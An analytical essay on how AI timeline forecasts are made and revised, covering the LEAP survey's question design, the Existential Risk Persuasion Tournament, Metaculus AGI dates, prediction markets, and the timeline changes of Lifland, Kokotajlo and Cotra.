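In the panel's first survey, panelists read descriptions of three versions of the year 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They then estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each version as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

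The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that an expert's probability for an outcome differs from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Adapting titotal's numbers, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will if it doesn't, because some people are easily impressed. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. The institute scores this type of question by squared error, so the best answer is 36%. Under absolute error, it would be 20%.

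Conversely, an expert who had the same opinion of the panel, understood the question and answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The published number could therefore come from people who think rapid progress is quite possible or from people who think it is very unlikely, depending on what they expect of their colleagues.

Most panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The scenarios were three and a half pages long, and titotal thinks many people simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered the survey, admitted doing this. If most panelists did the same, the original reading was nearly right by accident, but nobody can tell how many did.

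The institute corrected its paper and launch post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, defended the design. He argued that nobody could score a plain question about progress, since people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, and that a group's verdict is worth more than one stubborn person's. He also said the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings, which is fair, since this was one question out of 18. But titotal responds that one question cannot separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel, and suggests asking about each separately.

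Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. If the lowest option already assumes a lot of progress, it may pull answers upwards. That would affect the level of the forecasts much more than any change between two surveys that used the same wording.

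### Four months of trying to persuade

The institute has also tested how far people change their forecasts when others argue with them. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on the risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they deliberated in four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

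The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and remained so after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views". Karger et al. (2023) also found minimal convergence in the full report, *Forecasting existential risks*.

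Two people who respect each other's judgement should move closer together as they explain their forecasts. Suppose one gives a disaster a 10% chance and the other 1%, and each comes to think the other's reasoning is as good as their own. If both adopted the geometric mean of their odds (1 to 9 and 1 to 99), they would arrive at about 3%. If they stay at 10% and 1% after months of explanation, either they give each other's judgement almost no weight or their starting assumptions are so far apart that the arguments barely change their estimates.

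This is fairly strong evidence against one kind of contagion. If a persuasive case for AI danger could convince any group of intelligent people who listened to it, it should have convinced the superforecasters, who were paid to engage with it. By contrast, the Zurich students drifted towards one another's guesses about murder statistics within five rounds. The difference suggests that people copy more readily when they have no settled view.

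The tournament provides much less evidence about whether forecasters copied others in their own group. If the superforecasters had all moved towards other superforecasters, and the experts towards other experts, the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same. Forecasters who write about AI mostly read people whose judgement they already trust, and they are most likely to defer to those people.

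The tournament also focused more on risk than on dates, although the two are connected. In the institute's June 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Someone whose timeline shortens sharply therefore has reason to become more worried. Since nobody's estimate of long-run AI risk moved much during the tournament, probably few timelines moved much either.

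Forecasting stopped on October 31, 2022, a month before the launch of ChatGPT. Four months of organised debate had barely changed the forecasts of two groups. Over the following year, AI researchers moved their forecast date for HLMI 13 years earlier. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel changed their forecasts noticeably in nine months without any organised debate. These were different people answering different questions, but the comparison suggests that events change forecasters' minds more than arguments do.

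### Looking for the cruxes

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants from opposing schools of thought forecast the AI questions that divided them. Murphy and colleagues report that debate again did not easily resolve the disagreement, but that it helped identify cruxes, which are nearer-term questions on which the two sides expect different answers and whose outcome could bring them closer together.

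Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance, an enthusiast gives it 50%, and they agree that one crux is whether AI agents can complete month-long software projects by the end of next year. The sceptic thinks this is 20% likely and would raise their AGI forecast to 20% if it happened, so by the martingale rule they must lower it to about 1% if it doesn't. The enthusiast thinks it is 80% likely and would drop to 25% if it didn't happen, so they must rise to about 56% if it does. The gap between their forecasts would shrink from 45 points to 36 if the agents succeed and to 24 if they fail.

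Neither has conceded anything in the argument, but both have said in advance what would change their forecasts and by how much. If the sceptic later jumps to 40% when the agents succeed, the 20 points beyond the stated forecast need another explanation, possibly a change of mood. Murphy and colleagues kept the forecasting in LEAP but left out teams and discussion because talking had settled so little. They plan to search the panel's answers for near-term questions that divide those who expect fast progress from those who expect slow progress.

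## What moves the Metaculus AGI date and the prediction markets?

The LEAP panel has repeated its question about AI's impact only once. Metaculus forecasters can revise their AGI dates on any day and have been doing so since 2020, so their combined date shows, to within weeks, when opinion moved, but it is harder to tell which forecasters changed their minds.

### How Metaculus produces a date

Metaculus users compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes rather than betting money, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. On a date question, each user draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and leaves out bots by default.

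On Metaculus, a forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it, so a date entered in 2021 and never updated still counts, though with little weight. As a rule of thumb, about √n new forecasts can substantially move the community prediction on a question with n forecasters. The main AGI question has about 1,900 forecasters, so new forecasts from about 44 people can move its date substantially.

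When a question opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while so that the first few answers don't anchor the rest. For the AGI questions that period ended years ago, and people now see the current date before they give their own, unless they have hidden it in their settings. The page also lists "key factors" that users have proposed. In early December 2026, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* listed the AI Futures Project's November forecast update among them, as a reason to expect AGI sooner. A newcomer therefore meets the consensus and the opinion of some well-known forecasters on the same screen. (Not every factor is so weighty. A year earlier, 22 people had voted for a joke about an AI going to art school in Vienna.)

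Metaculus bases scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, averaged over the time the question was open. As with LEAP's prizes, honest forecasts score best on average. But according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, people can also earn decent scores by copying the community prediction, because it beats most individuals. Metaculus therefore hides it for longer on many tournament questions.

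If a Metaculus question resolves early, forecasters score zero for the rest of its scheduled run. The main AGI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If AGI arrived in April 2030, the question would have run for 9.6 of its 179 years, and a forecaster who had scored 100 points throughout would finish with about five. Each year of forecasting that well adds 0.6 points, and forecasters receive them only when the question resolves. People who keep their AGI forecasts up to date must therefore have some other reason, most likely an interest in AI news.

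### The two AGI questions

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, usually called the weak and the strong one. For each, forecasters predict when someone will publicly announce a single system that can do four things. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* sets out the criteria.

| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test (judges try to tell machine from human) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges do their best to unmask the machine |
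| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
| Mathematics or code | Beat 75% of students on SAT mathematics, reading images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its top answer |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |

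### The date since 2020

The next table combines Metaculus' own pages with figures recorded at the time by the news site The Decoder (in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*), the reference site Longterm Wiki, 80,000 Hours, and a page on the play-money market Manifold.

| When | Weak question | Strong question | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
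| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Turn of 2025 | December 2026 | July 2031 | Metaculus (weak), 80,000 Hours (strong) |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| December 2025 | – | May 2033 | Manifold |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
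| June 2026 | June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The weak date moved a long way before the second row. It had fallen to 2032 by August 2020, about two months after OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3. That looks like a response to evidence, although the question had started the year with only about 20 forecasters, so a dozen newcomers could have moved the date that far. The date then rose fifteen years, to 2047, by October 2021. A forecaster who gave AGI a constant chance each year would have moved their median only a year or so later in that time.

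Nothing obvious explains that rise. One guess at the time was disappointment that GPT-4 had not appeared. But in a comment on Leong's (2023) post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern recalled 2021 as a year full of research showing that larger models kept getting better. The strong AGI date also moved later during 2021, then began to fall steeply around December. Gwern could not find a trigger for that fall either, since the impressive systems that came to mind all appeared in February 2022 or later. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify the month when the trend reversed.

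The trigger is much clearer in the spring of 2022, when DeepMind, Google and OpenAI published Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 within about ten days. The weak AGI date moved from 2043 to 2039 in one week. That shift came from fewer than 18 new forecasts on a question with 298 forecasters.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived during the following year, and the weak date moved almost 17 years earlier and the strong date about 26. AI researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier over a similar period. But the weak question had 747 forecasters by the end of that year, so at least 60% of them had joined since the previous spring. A large part of the Metaculus shift could come from newcomers who had always expected AGI soon, or who joined because ChatGPT had just convinced them it was near.

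Metaculus's strong AGI date hardly changed from spring 2023 to the start of 2025. It then moved more than a year earlier within weeks, soon after OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaper rival. By October it had moved three years later. No single release accounts for that reversal, and the question gained about 300 forecasters over the same period, many times the number needed to move the date. Around the turn of 2026, 80,000 Hours put the date later still, at November 2033, while the Manifold page had May 2033. Two readings from about the same time differ by six months, which suggests that changes of a few months mean little.

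In 2026 the Metaculus AGI date moved about three years earlier, and at one point stood at November 2030. The early part of this shift followed strong results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a rapid spread of coding agents, which AI Futures Project cited when it revised its own forecast. METR's report on Anthropic came out in November. The question gained only about a hundred forecasters that year, so newcomers explain less of this shift than of earlier ones.

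One of Leong's commenters fitted a straight line to the forecast dates for strong AGI up to early 2023 and found that they moved 5.5 years earlier each year. If that trend had continued, the forecast date would have matched the current date on October 9, 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave October 31, 2023. Both days passed without AGI. If a trend in past revisions could be extended like this, rational forecasters would already have moved their forecasts to the date it implied.

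### Do the forecasts have momentum?

If a crowd absorbs news slowly, or its members copy one another over several days, its forecast tends to keep moving in the same direction. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a wartime forecast on Metaculus that fell almost every day for twenty days, and wondered why nobody had corrected it sooner. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for this pattern in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by comparing each day's change in the community prediction with the next day's.

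On most questions, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, as happens when one person's odd answer shifts a question with few forecasters and others then pull it back. The questions with the most forecasters showed slight momentum. The correlation between one day's change and the next was perhaps 0.1, judging by eye, so a ten-point rise would suggest about one more point the next day. The effect was gone after two days, and even the one-day momentum may not be real, according to the analysis.

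That is mildly reassuring, since stale forecasts and slow copying should cause drift that lasts more than a day. But the test covered probabilities on ordinary questions, and moods about AGI seem to last for months. Drift that slow would barely show up in day-to-day changes.

Forecasters also show little sign of crowding together as more people answer a question. They enter the exact current median more often than one would expect, but across 626 questions that resolved within a year, the middle half of forecasts spanned about 21 percentage points both when eight people had answered and when 32 had.

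Metaculus forecasts have been less accurate on questions where they moved more. Across 1,374 resolved questions, total belief movement (the sum of squared changes) over the second half of each question's life had a correlation of 0.26 with squared error. The first half was left out to exclude erratic early forecasts. On the 33 AI questions the correlation was 0.28, but with so few questions, chance would produce one at least that strong about one time in nine. Taken at face value, these correlations suggest that revising made the forecasts worse.

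The usual objection is that questions with a lot of movement are harder, because surprising news makes people revise. A rational forecast that starts at 50% should move about five times as much, on average, as one that starts at 5%, and it will also have a larger average error. Even perfect forecasters would therefore show the same correlation between movement and error, so we can't use it to judge whether people revised too much.

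### Why the dates are hard to read

Because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, the mix of views behind the community prediction can change even when nobody new joins. Suppose an impressive model comes out and 100 enthusiasts return to the strong question and shorten their dates, while the other 1,800 forecasters are unmoved and don't visit. The community prediction now mostly reflects the 100. The others could correct this by reaffirming their forecasts, which Metaculus allows, but they have the least reason to log in.

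More oddly, the weak date has stayed about two years away. It was a little over 24 months away in March 2023, 24 in December 2024, 22 in July 2025, just under 24 in October 2025 and 24 in June 2026. A rational forecaster could produce this record by giving such a system a constant 29% chance of arriving each year, and would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing none arrive between March 2023 and June 2026. But the weak date moved eight months later between October 2025 and June 2026, while the strong date came forward.

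The criteria are probably the cause. On the weak question, any company that trains a model on much of the web would struggle to show that it had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and companies have little commercial reason to build a system that plays *Montezuma's Revenge*. Forecasters who expect ever more capable AI may still doubt that anyone will run all the tests on one system and announce the result. The model car task similarly pushes back forecasts on the strong question. Someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2028 but capable robots only in 2032 should answer 2032. Others think the criteria are too easy to meet. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put the chance at 76% that the system which meets the criteria won't deserve to be called AGI.

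Forecasts on related questions have also been inconsistent. In October 2025, the forecast dates for weak and strong AGI were 68 months apart, but on a third question the community predicted only 33 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. Superintelligence should take longer to reach than strong AGI, so 33 months looks far too short. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* had found the same conflict earlier, with gaps of 57 and 26 months.

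Different crowds could explain some of it, since only 332 people had answered the third question and more than 1,700 had answered each of the others. Some people may have forgotten to update one forecast after changing another. But the numbers can conflict even if the same people answer every question consistently:

| Forecaster | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |
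| B | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 |
| Median | 2027 | 2036 | 1 |

The median dates are nine years apart, but the median gap between each forecaster's own two dates is one year. Subtracting one community prediction from another may therefore give a gap that no forecaster expects.

### Would money do better?

On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy shares with real money, and the price of a share that pays $1 if an event happens serves as its probability. Manifold works similarly with play money. In principle, letting traders choose how much to bet fixes a weakness that *Metaculus and medians* describes. Metaculus forecasters cannot make that choice, so someone who knows the subject well counts no more than someone guessing. The median does protect the result from a few people with wild views, and on questions that both sites have asked, Metaculus has been more accurate than Manifold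 on average.

A market can fail to react, as a copy of the strong question on Manifold shows. Traders' expected year on *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 a year later, with 23 traders at both times. Over the same twelve months, the Metaculus date moved about three years later and then began to move earlier again. Manifold's figure is a mean, which distant dates pull upwards, so its level isn't comparable with the Metaculus median, but it should still have moved more. Presumably it didn't because hardly anyone traded.

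Real-money markets give people a stronger reason to trade, but they also tie up funds that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a share costs 40 cents at the start of 2027 and pays $1 at the end of 2035 if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who believes the chance is 50% expects a 25% profit, or 2.5% a year over nine years. The same 40 cents in a bond paying 4% a year would grow to 57 cents, so buying the share makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 57%.

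A share that pays out if AGI has not arrived costs 60 cents, which would grow to 85 in the bond. So betting against AGI makes sense only for someone who puts its chance below 15%. The price of a share that pays out if AGI arrives can stay at 40 cents whether every trader puts the chance at 20% or at 55%. If each side also pays two cents in fees or in the gap between buying and selling prices, the range of beliefs at which nobody trades widens to roughly 12–60%. An exchange that paid interest on stakes would narrow that range.

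Traders can avoid the wait by selling early. Someone who buys at 40 cents and sells at 50 a year later earns 25%, whether or not AGI ever comes. But that profit depends on what other traders will believe next year, so traders gain as much from anticipating a change of mood as a change in the facts. Short-dated contracts also avoid the wait, but they can't separate forecasters who disagree about when AGI will arrive after the contract ends. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim to have developed AGI that year, an estimate that people expecting AGI in 2029 and people expecting it in 2060 could both accept.

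Even when traders are patient, forecasts depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that people on both kinds of site exploit technicalities in the resolution criteria, and reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Metaculus excludes AI forecasters from its default AGI date, but human forecasters can still consult them.

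Manifold users have also bet on the Metaculus date. One market resolves yes if, at any point in 2026, the strong AGI date is earlier than 2030. In early December the date was April 15, 2030, fifteen weeks too late, and a few dozen new forecasts on Metaculus could have moved it enough to settle the bet.

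## What did individual forecasters say changed their minds before 2025?

Metaculus users can change a forecast without giving reasons, but some individual forecasters explain their changes. Three of them left dated records from well before 2025: Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, both now at the AI Futures Project, and Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model dominated the debate for several years. Their reasons include new evidence, further thinking about facts they already had, and the influence of other people.

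### Lifland and Kokotajlo

In January 2026, AI Futures Project published a history of the two forecasters' AGI medians, based partly on old public statements and partly on memory. The project defines AGI roughly as an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though several of the older forecasts used other definitions.

| Forecaster | When | Median date | Stated reason |
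|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2021 | 2060 | Similar to the published view of Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy |
| Lifland | July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests |
| Lifland | January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's 2022 revision |
| Lifland | Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten; at least partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
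| Lifland | December 2024 | 2032 | A new model gave earlier dates than expected, and AI did better than expected on a set of machine-learning research tasks |
| Kokotajlo | 2018 | About 2070 | None |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2020 | About 2050 | None |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 | 2027 | Mostly public information |

Lifland's best-documented revision came in July 2022, after AI systems improved much faster than Lifland and other forecasters had predicted on two tests. These were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Lifland's probability of AGI by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%. Justifying that change requires evidence roughly twice as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Two large surprises in the same direction could reasonably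 be evidence that strong.

The largest revision has a much weaker explanation. Lifland's median moved 12 years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024, halving the expected wait from 28 years to 14, but Lifland no longer remembers exactly why. Lifland has also forgotten most of the reasons for the move to 2035. These two revisions account for 15 of the 28 years by which the median fell between 2021 and the end of 2024.

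Forecasters seldom cite the people they spend time with as a reason for changing their minds, as Lifland did about mid-2024. The influence may have been small. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2027. If the others Lifland was spending time with expected much the same, his move from 2038 to 2035 took him about a quarter of the way to their view. In 2021 Lifland had deliberately discounted such people's views, reasoning that people work on AI safety partly because they expect AGI soon. By 2024 AI had advanced faster than he expected, which was a good reason to discount them less.

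AI Futures Project guessed Kokotajlo's early medians from two probabilities he gave. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave a similar milestone a 40% chance. His November 2020 forecast was a 50% chance by 2030 of a "point of no return", after which it would be too late to prevent a catastrophe from AI. That point could come before AGI, so part of the apparent 20-year fall in his median may come from the change in what he was forecasting.

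The history doesn't explain that fall, but Kokotajlo has since offered a reason. Cotra had published her model two months earlier, and he recalls changing each number he disagreed with in its spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. He thinks this changed his intuitions, although he finds it hard to be sure. A critic replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters probably start with an intuition and then look for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this and that intuition still plays a central role in his own forecasts. GPT-3 had also come out that June, so new evidence, a new model and a prior hunch could all have contributed.

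His reasoning in 2021 is better documented, because he wrote it down before the events. That August he published a story describing each year up to 2026. He told Collier (2026), in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had looked at Cotra's work, seen how quickly companies were making models larger, and extended the trend. He also asked at each step what the obvious next use of the technology would be. He says that writing a detailed story can show that a future is more or less plausible than it seemed.

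His forecast moved from 2029 to 2027 around the time he took a job at OpenAI. The history puts his arrival in late 2022, but it also quotes him as saying he joined early that year with a median of 2029, so he may have changed his mind after some months inside the company. He said at the time that most of the change came from public information, not from what he had seen at OpenAI. But the public events he mentioned hardly explain a two-year shift. An AI had learned the negotiation game Diplomacy sooner than he expected, though by a method he thought would not generalise well, and the reception of ChatGPT suggested to him that events were "basically on trend".

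His median then stayed at 2027 until January 2025. He gave no reason for leaving it there, although a forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI would have moved the median to 2029 by then. Keeping 2027 made sense only if AI was hitting the milestones he expected on the way to AGI.

### How Cotra's model reached 2050

Cotra discussed the model with Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI* while she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on reducing the risks from AI. The model forecast transformative AI, meaning software that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra took this to mean that the world economy would grow by 20–30% a year if people used the software wherever it was profitable, which is a more demanding milestone than most definitions of AGI.

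The model compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation that a developer can afford. Computation is counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year y in which

S(y) × H(y) × A(y) ≥ R

Here S(y) is the amount a developer will spend on one training run, H(y) is the FLOP a dollar buys, and A(y) is how many times more efficient training methods have become since 2020. R is the computation training would have needed with 2020 methods. Nobody knew R, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, which is why people call the model Bio Anchors. One guess was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another was the total for all animal brains over evolution.

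The model gave a median of about 2050. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argues that the model's structure was sound and that most of its error came from one number, the growth of A. He draws on work by John Crox, who compared Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model with measured data from 2020 to 2025. The forecasts had implied that total effective computation, the product of S, H and A, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Training methods improved by about 200% a year, while the forecasts had assumed 30%.

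We can check how much each error mattered with a simplified version. Suppose growth is constant and R was twelve orders of magnitude beyond what developers were using in 2020, the size of gap Alexander mentions.

| Growth assumptions | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The original forecasts | 3.6× | 22 |
| Correcting only spending, prices and length of training | 4.7× | 18 |
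| Correcting only the efficiency of training methods | 8.3× | 13 |
| Correcting everything | 10.7× | 12 |

Correcting the efficiency figure alone removes nine of the ten years of error, which supports Alexander's diagnosis. (Cotra's own dates were later than this sketch because she expected growth to slow down eventually.)

Cotra had warned readers about that figure, writing that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of the 2012 one. The computation required halved every 16 months. Cotra thought that progress on such a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards transformative AI, so she assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years. Instead, it understated progress, because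 researchers had already made the simplest improvements on the easy task of matching a 2012 result, while methods for the hardest tasks improved much faster.

### What changed Cotra's mind by 2022

Two years later Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. Her probability by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which she calculated as a likelihood ratio of about 3. The AI researchers made a smaller revision between 2022 and 2023, with a ratio of about 2. The table starts with Cotra's reasons for a shorter timeline, which she gave roughly in order of importance, and ends with her two reasons for a longer one.

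| Reason | Effect on date | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that automates most AI research would be enough | Earlier | Reflection and conversation |
| The first such systems need not learn new skills as efficiently as people do | Earlier | Reflection and conversation |
| Much larger language models might be nearly sufficient | Earlier | Reflection |
| Profits and AI's own help would speed up research | Earlier | Reflection and conversation |
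| Larger models had kept improving | Slightly earlier | Event |
| AI beat forecasts on some tests | Earlier, by an uncertain amount | Event |
| A dollar already bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Earlier | Correction of an error |
| A brain-sized model would need more training data than she had assumed | Later | New research |
| Companies had made less commercial use of language models than she expected | Later | Event |

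Cotra said that most of the change came from "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than from events. For three of her top four reasons, she thanked specific people, including Kokotajlo and the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano.

Her top reason also changed what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that could do most of the work of AI research would change the world almost as quickly, because it would soon produce the more capable system. If it made AI research ten times faster, ten years of remaining work would take one. This is a good argument, but it didn't depend on anything that happened between 2020 and 2022.

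Cotra might have foreseen in 2020 that further reflection would move her forecast to an earlier date. One participant in a later dispute recalled that footnotes in her 2020 report mentioned advisers she respected who expected transformative AI sooner, based on their views about how long the training tasks would need to be. Much the same considerations had persuaded her by 2022. If she expected to keep talking to those advisers and to find them convincing, she should have moved part of the way towards their view in 2020.

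She listed several possible biases herself. She had published a late date, which gave her an incentive to revise slowly to avoid looking unreasonable. But most of her friends believed in short timelines at a gut level, she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early, and she spent far more time picturing fast progress than slow progress. She thought the revision might have put her at about the median of the people she spent the most time with.

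Very short timelines had also become more common on LessWrong, the web forum where Cotra published both forecasts. Her update came out before ChatGPT, so public excitement over chatbots can't have caused it. She has since moved further, to a median of 2031 or 2032 for a weaker milestone. Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) notes that in March 2026 she published an article saying she had underestimated AI again.

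### Did social pressure shape the numbers?

A reader of Alexander's post suggested that Cotra's misjudged efficiency figure might not have mattered, because social pressure and the mood of the time had perhaps already more or less settled her answer. On this view, if she had estimated that figure correctly, she would have adjusted another until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader meant ordinary motivated thinking, not dishonesty. As a clue, the reader pointed to her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her even though reflection could have led her either way.

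Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for over two decades, makes a similar charge against Open Philanthropy as a whole. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) describes its staff as earnest people who did not realise how hard it is to form beliefs about AI timelines without being influenced by funders and friends. He invites anyone with inside knowledge to prove him wrong.

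Alexander replied to the reader that he had taken the idea seriously but found it less convincing the more he looked. He said Cotra had little choice about the number because Hernandez and Brown's was the only study of algorithmic progress available. Cotra did mention another study, from 2013, but set it aside because it mostly predated modern AI. Alexander added that even if she had rounded the number up instead of down, her date would still have been much too late. The simplified model partly supports him. Using Hernandez and Brown's figure without rounding shortens the wait from 22 years to 18, which is still well above the 12 years that the measured data give.

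The reader answered that the model had other adjustable parts. Cotra's 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none was simply a higher figure for the efficiency of training methods. She could have made most of them in 2020. Kokotajlo's experience supports the reader's point, since he got 2030 from the same spreadsheet within weeks of its publication. Alexander has explained why the model gave the wrong answer, but not why Cotra found it acceptable.

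Alexander also notes that the model's smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one. A forecaster who unconsciously preferred a late date would make errors like that. But three or four independent errors would all be in the same direction by chance between an eighth and a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of such a preference.

Several people answered Yudkowsky's invitation, including the philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the results of a 2017 exercise. In it, eight people, most of them staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these, 2034, is 16 years earlier than the median Cotra gave in 2020. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled a scare about timelines in 2017, when a couple of leading researchers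 began to argue that AGI could be five years away, soon after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players. So although Ord's participants drew their curves separately, they had probably all heard the same arguments.

MacAskill's impression was that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report did. If so, wanting to agree with colleagues would have pulled her date earlier, while wanting to seem credible to economists and other outsiders would have pulled it later. An explanation based on social pressure therefore has to specify whose approval mattered, or it could fit any date she might have published. The reader who proposed this explanation conceded that it is worryingly hard to disprove.

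Some forecasters probably published later dates than they privately expected. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter described a confidential 2018 talk by two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers. According to the commenter, the speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want to say so publicly, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. People who heard only the public statements would have thought experts took short timelines less seriously than they did.

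Other evidence in the same discussion suggests that a general desire to sound moderate is not the explanation. Cotra's 2020 report predicted that a single training run would cost a billion dollars by 2025. Two years later, superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Someone trying mainly to seem reasonable would be unlikely to publish a figure as high as Cotra's. A critic replied that Open Philanthropy later ran a contest for essays challenging its views on AI and gave all the prize money to entries that argued for longer timelines or lower risk. This suggests what the judges found persuasive, but they chose the winners well after Cotra published her forecast.

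Cotra's forecast of 2050 could still turn out well, because it was for 20–30% annual economic growth. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, points out that this is an extreme standard and puts his own median for it at around 2045. Much of the criticism compares Cotra's date for this growth with other people's dates for AGI.

### Whom people relied on

In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people chose to answer. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke and McCaffary (2023) report that respondents most often named Cotra and their own independent impressions, each at least twice as often as any answer besides these two. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky formed a middle group, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. Giving three points for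 a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

The people at the top were not independent of one another. Clarke and McCaffary group Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report together because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named all three people had in effect counted one school of thought three times.

The three forecasters in this section are connected to one another. Kokotajlo arrived at 2030 by adjusting Cotra's model. Cotra then shortened her timeline after conversations that included Kokotajlo, and Lifland thinks her revision may have contributed to the move from 2050 to 2038. By mid-2024 Lifland was also working with Kokotajlo on the scenario that became *AI 2027*. Each also had their own reasons, but their agreement that AGI is closer is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions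 would be.

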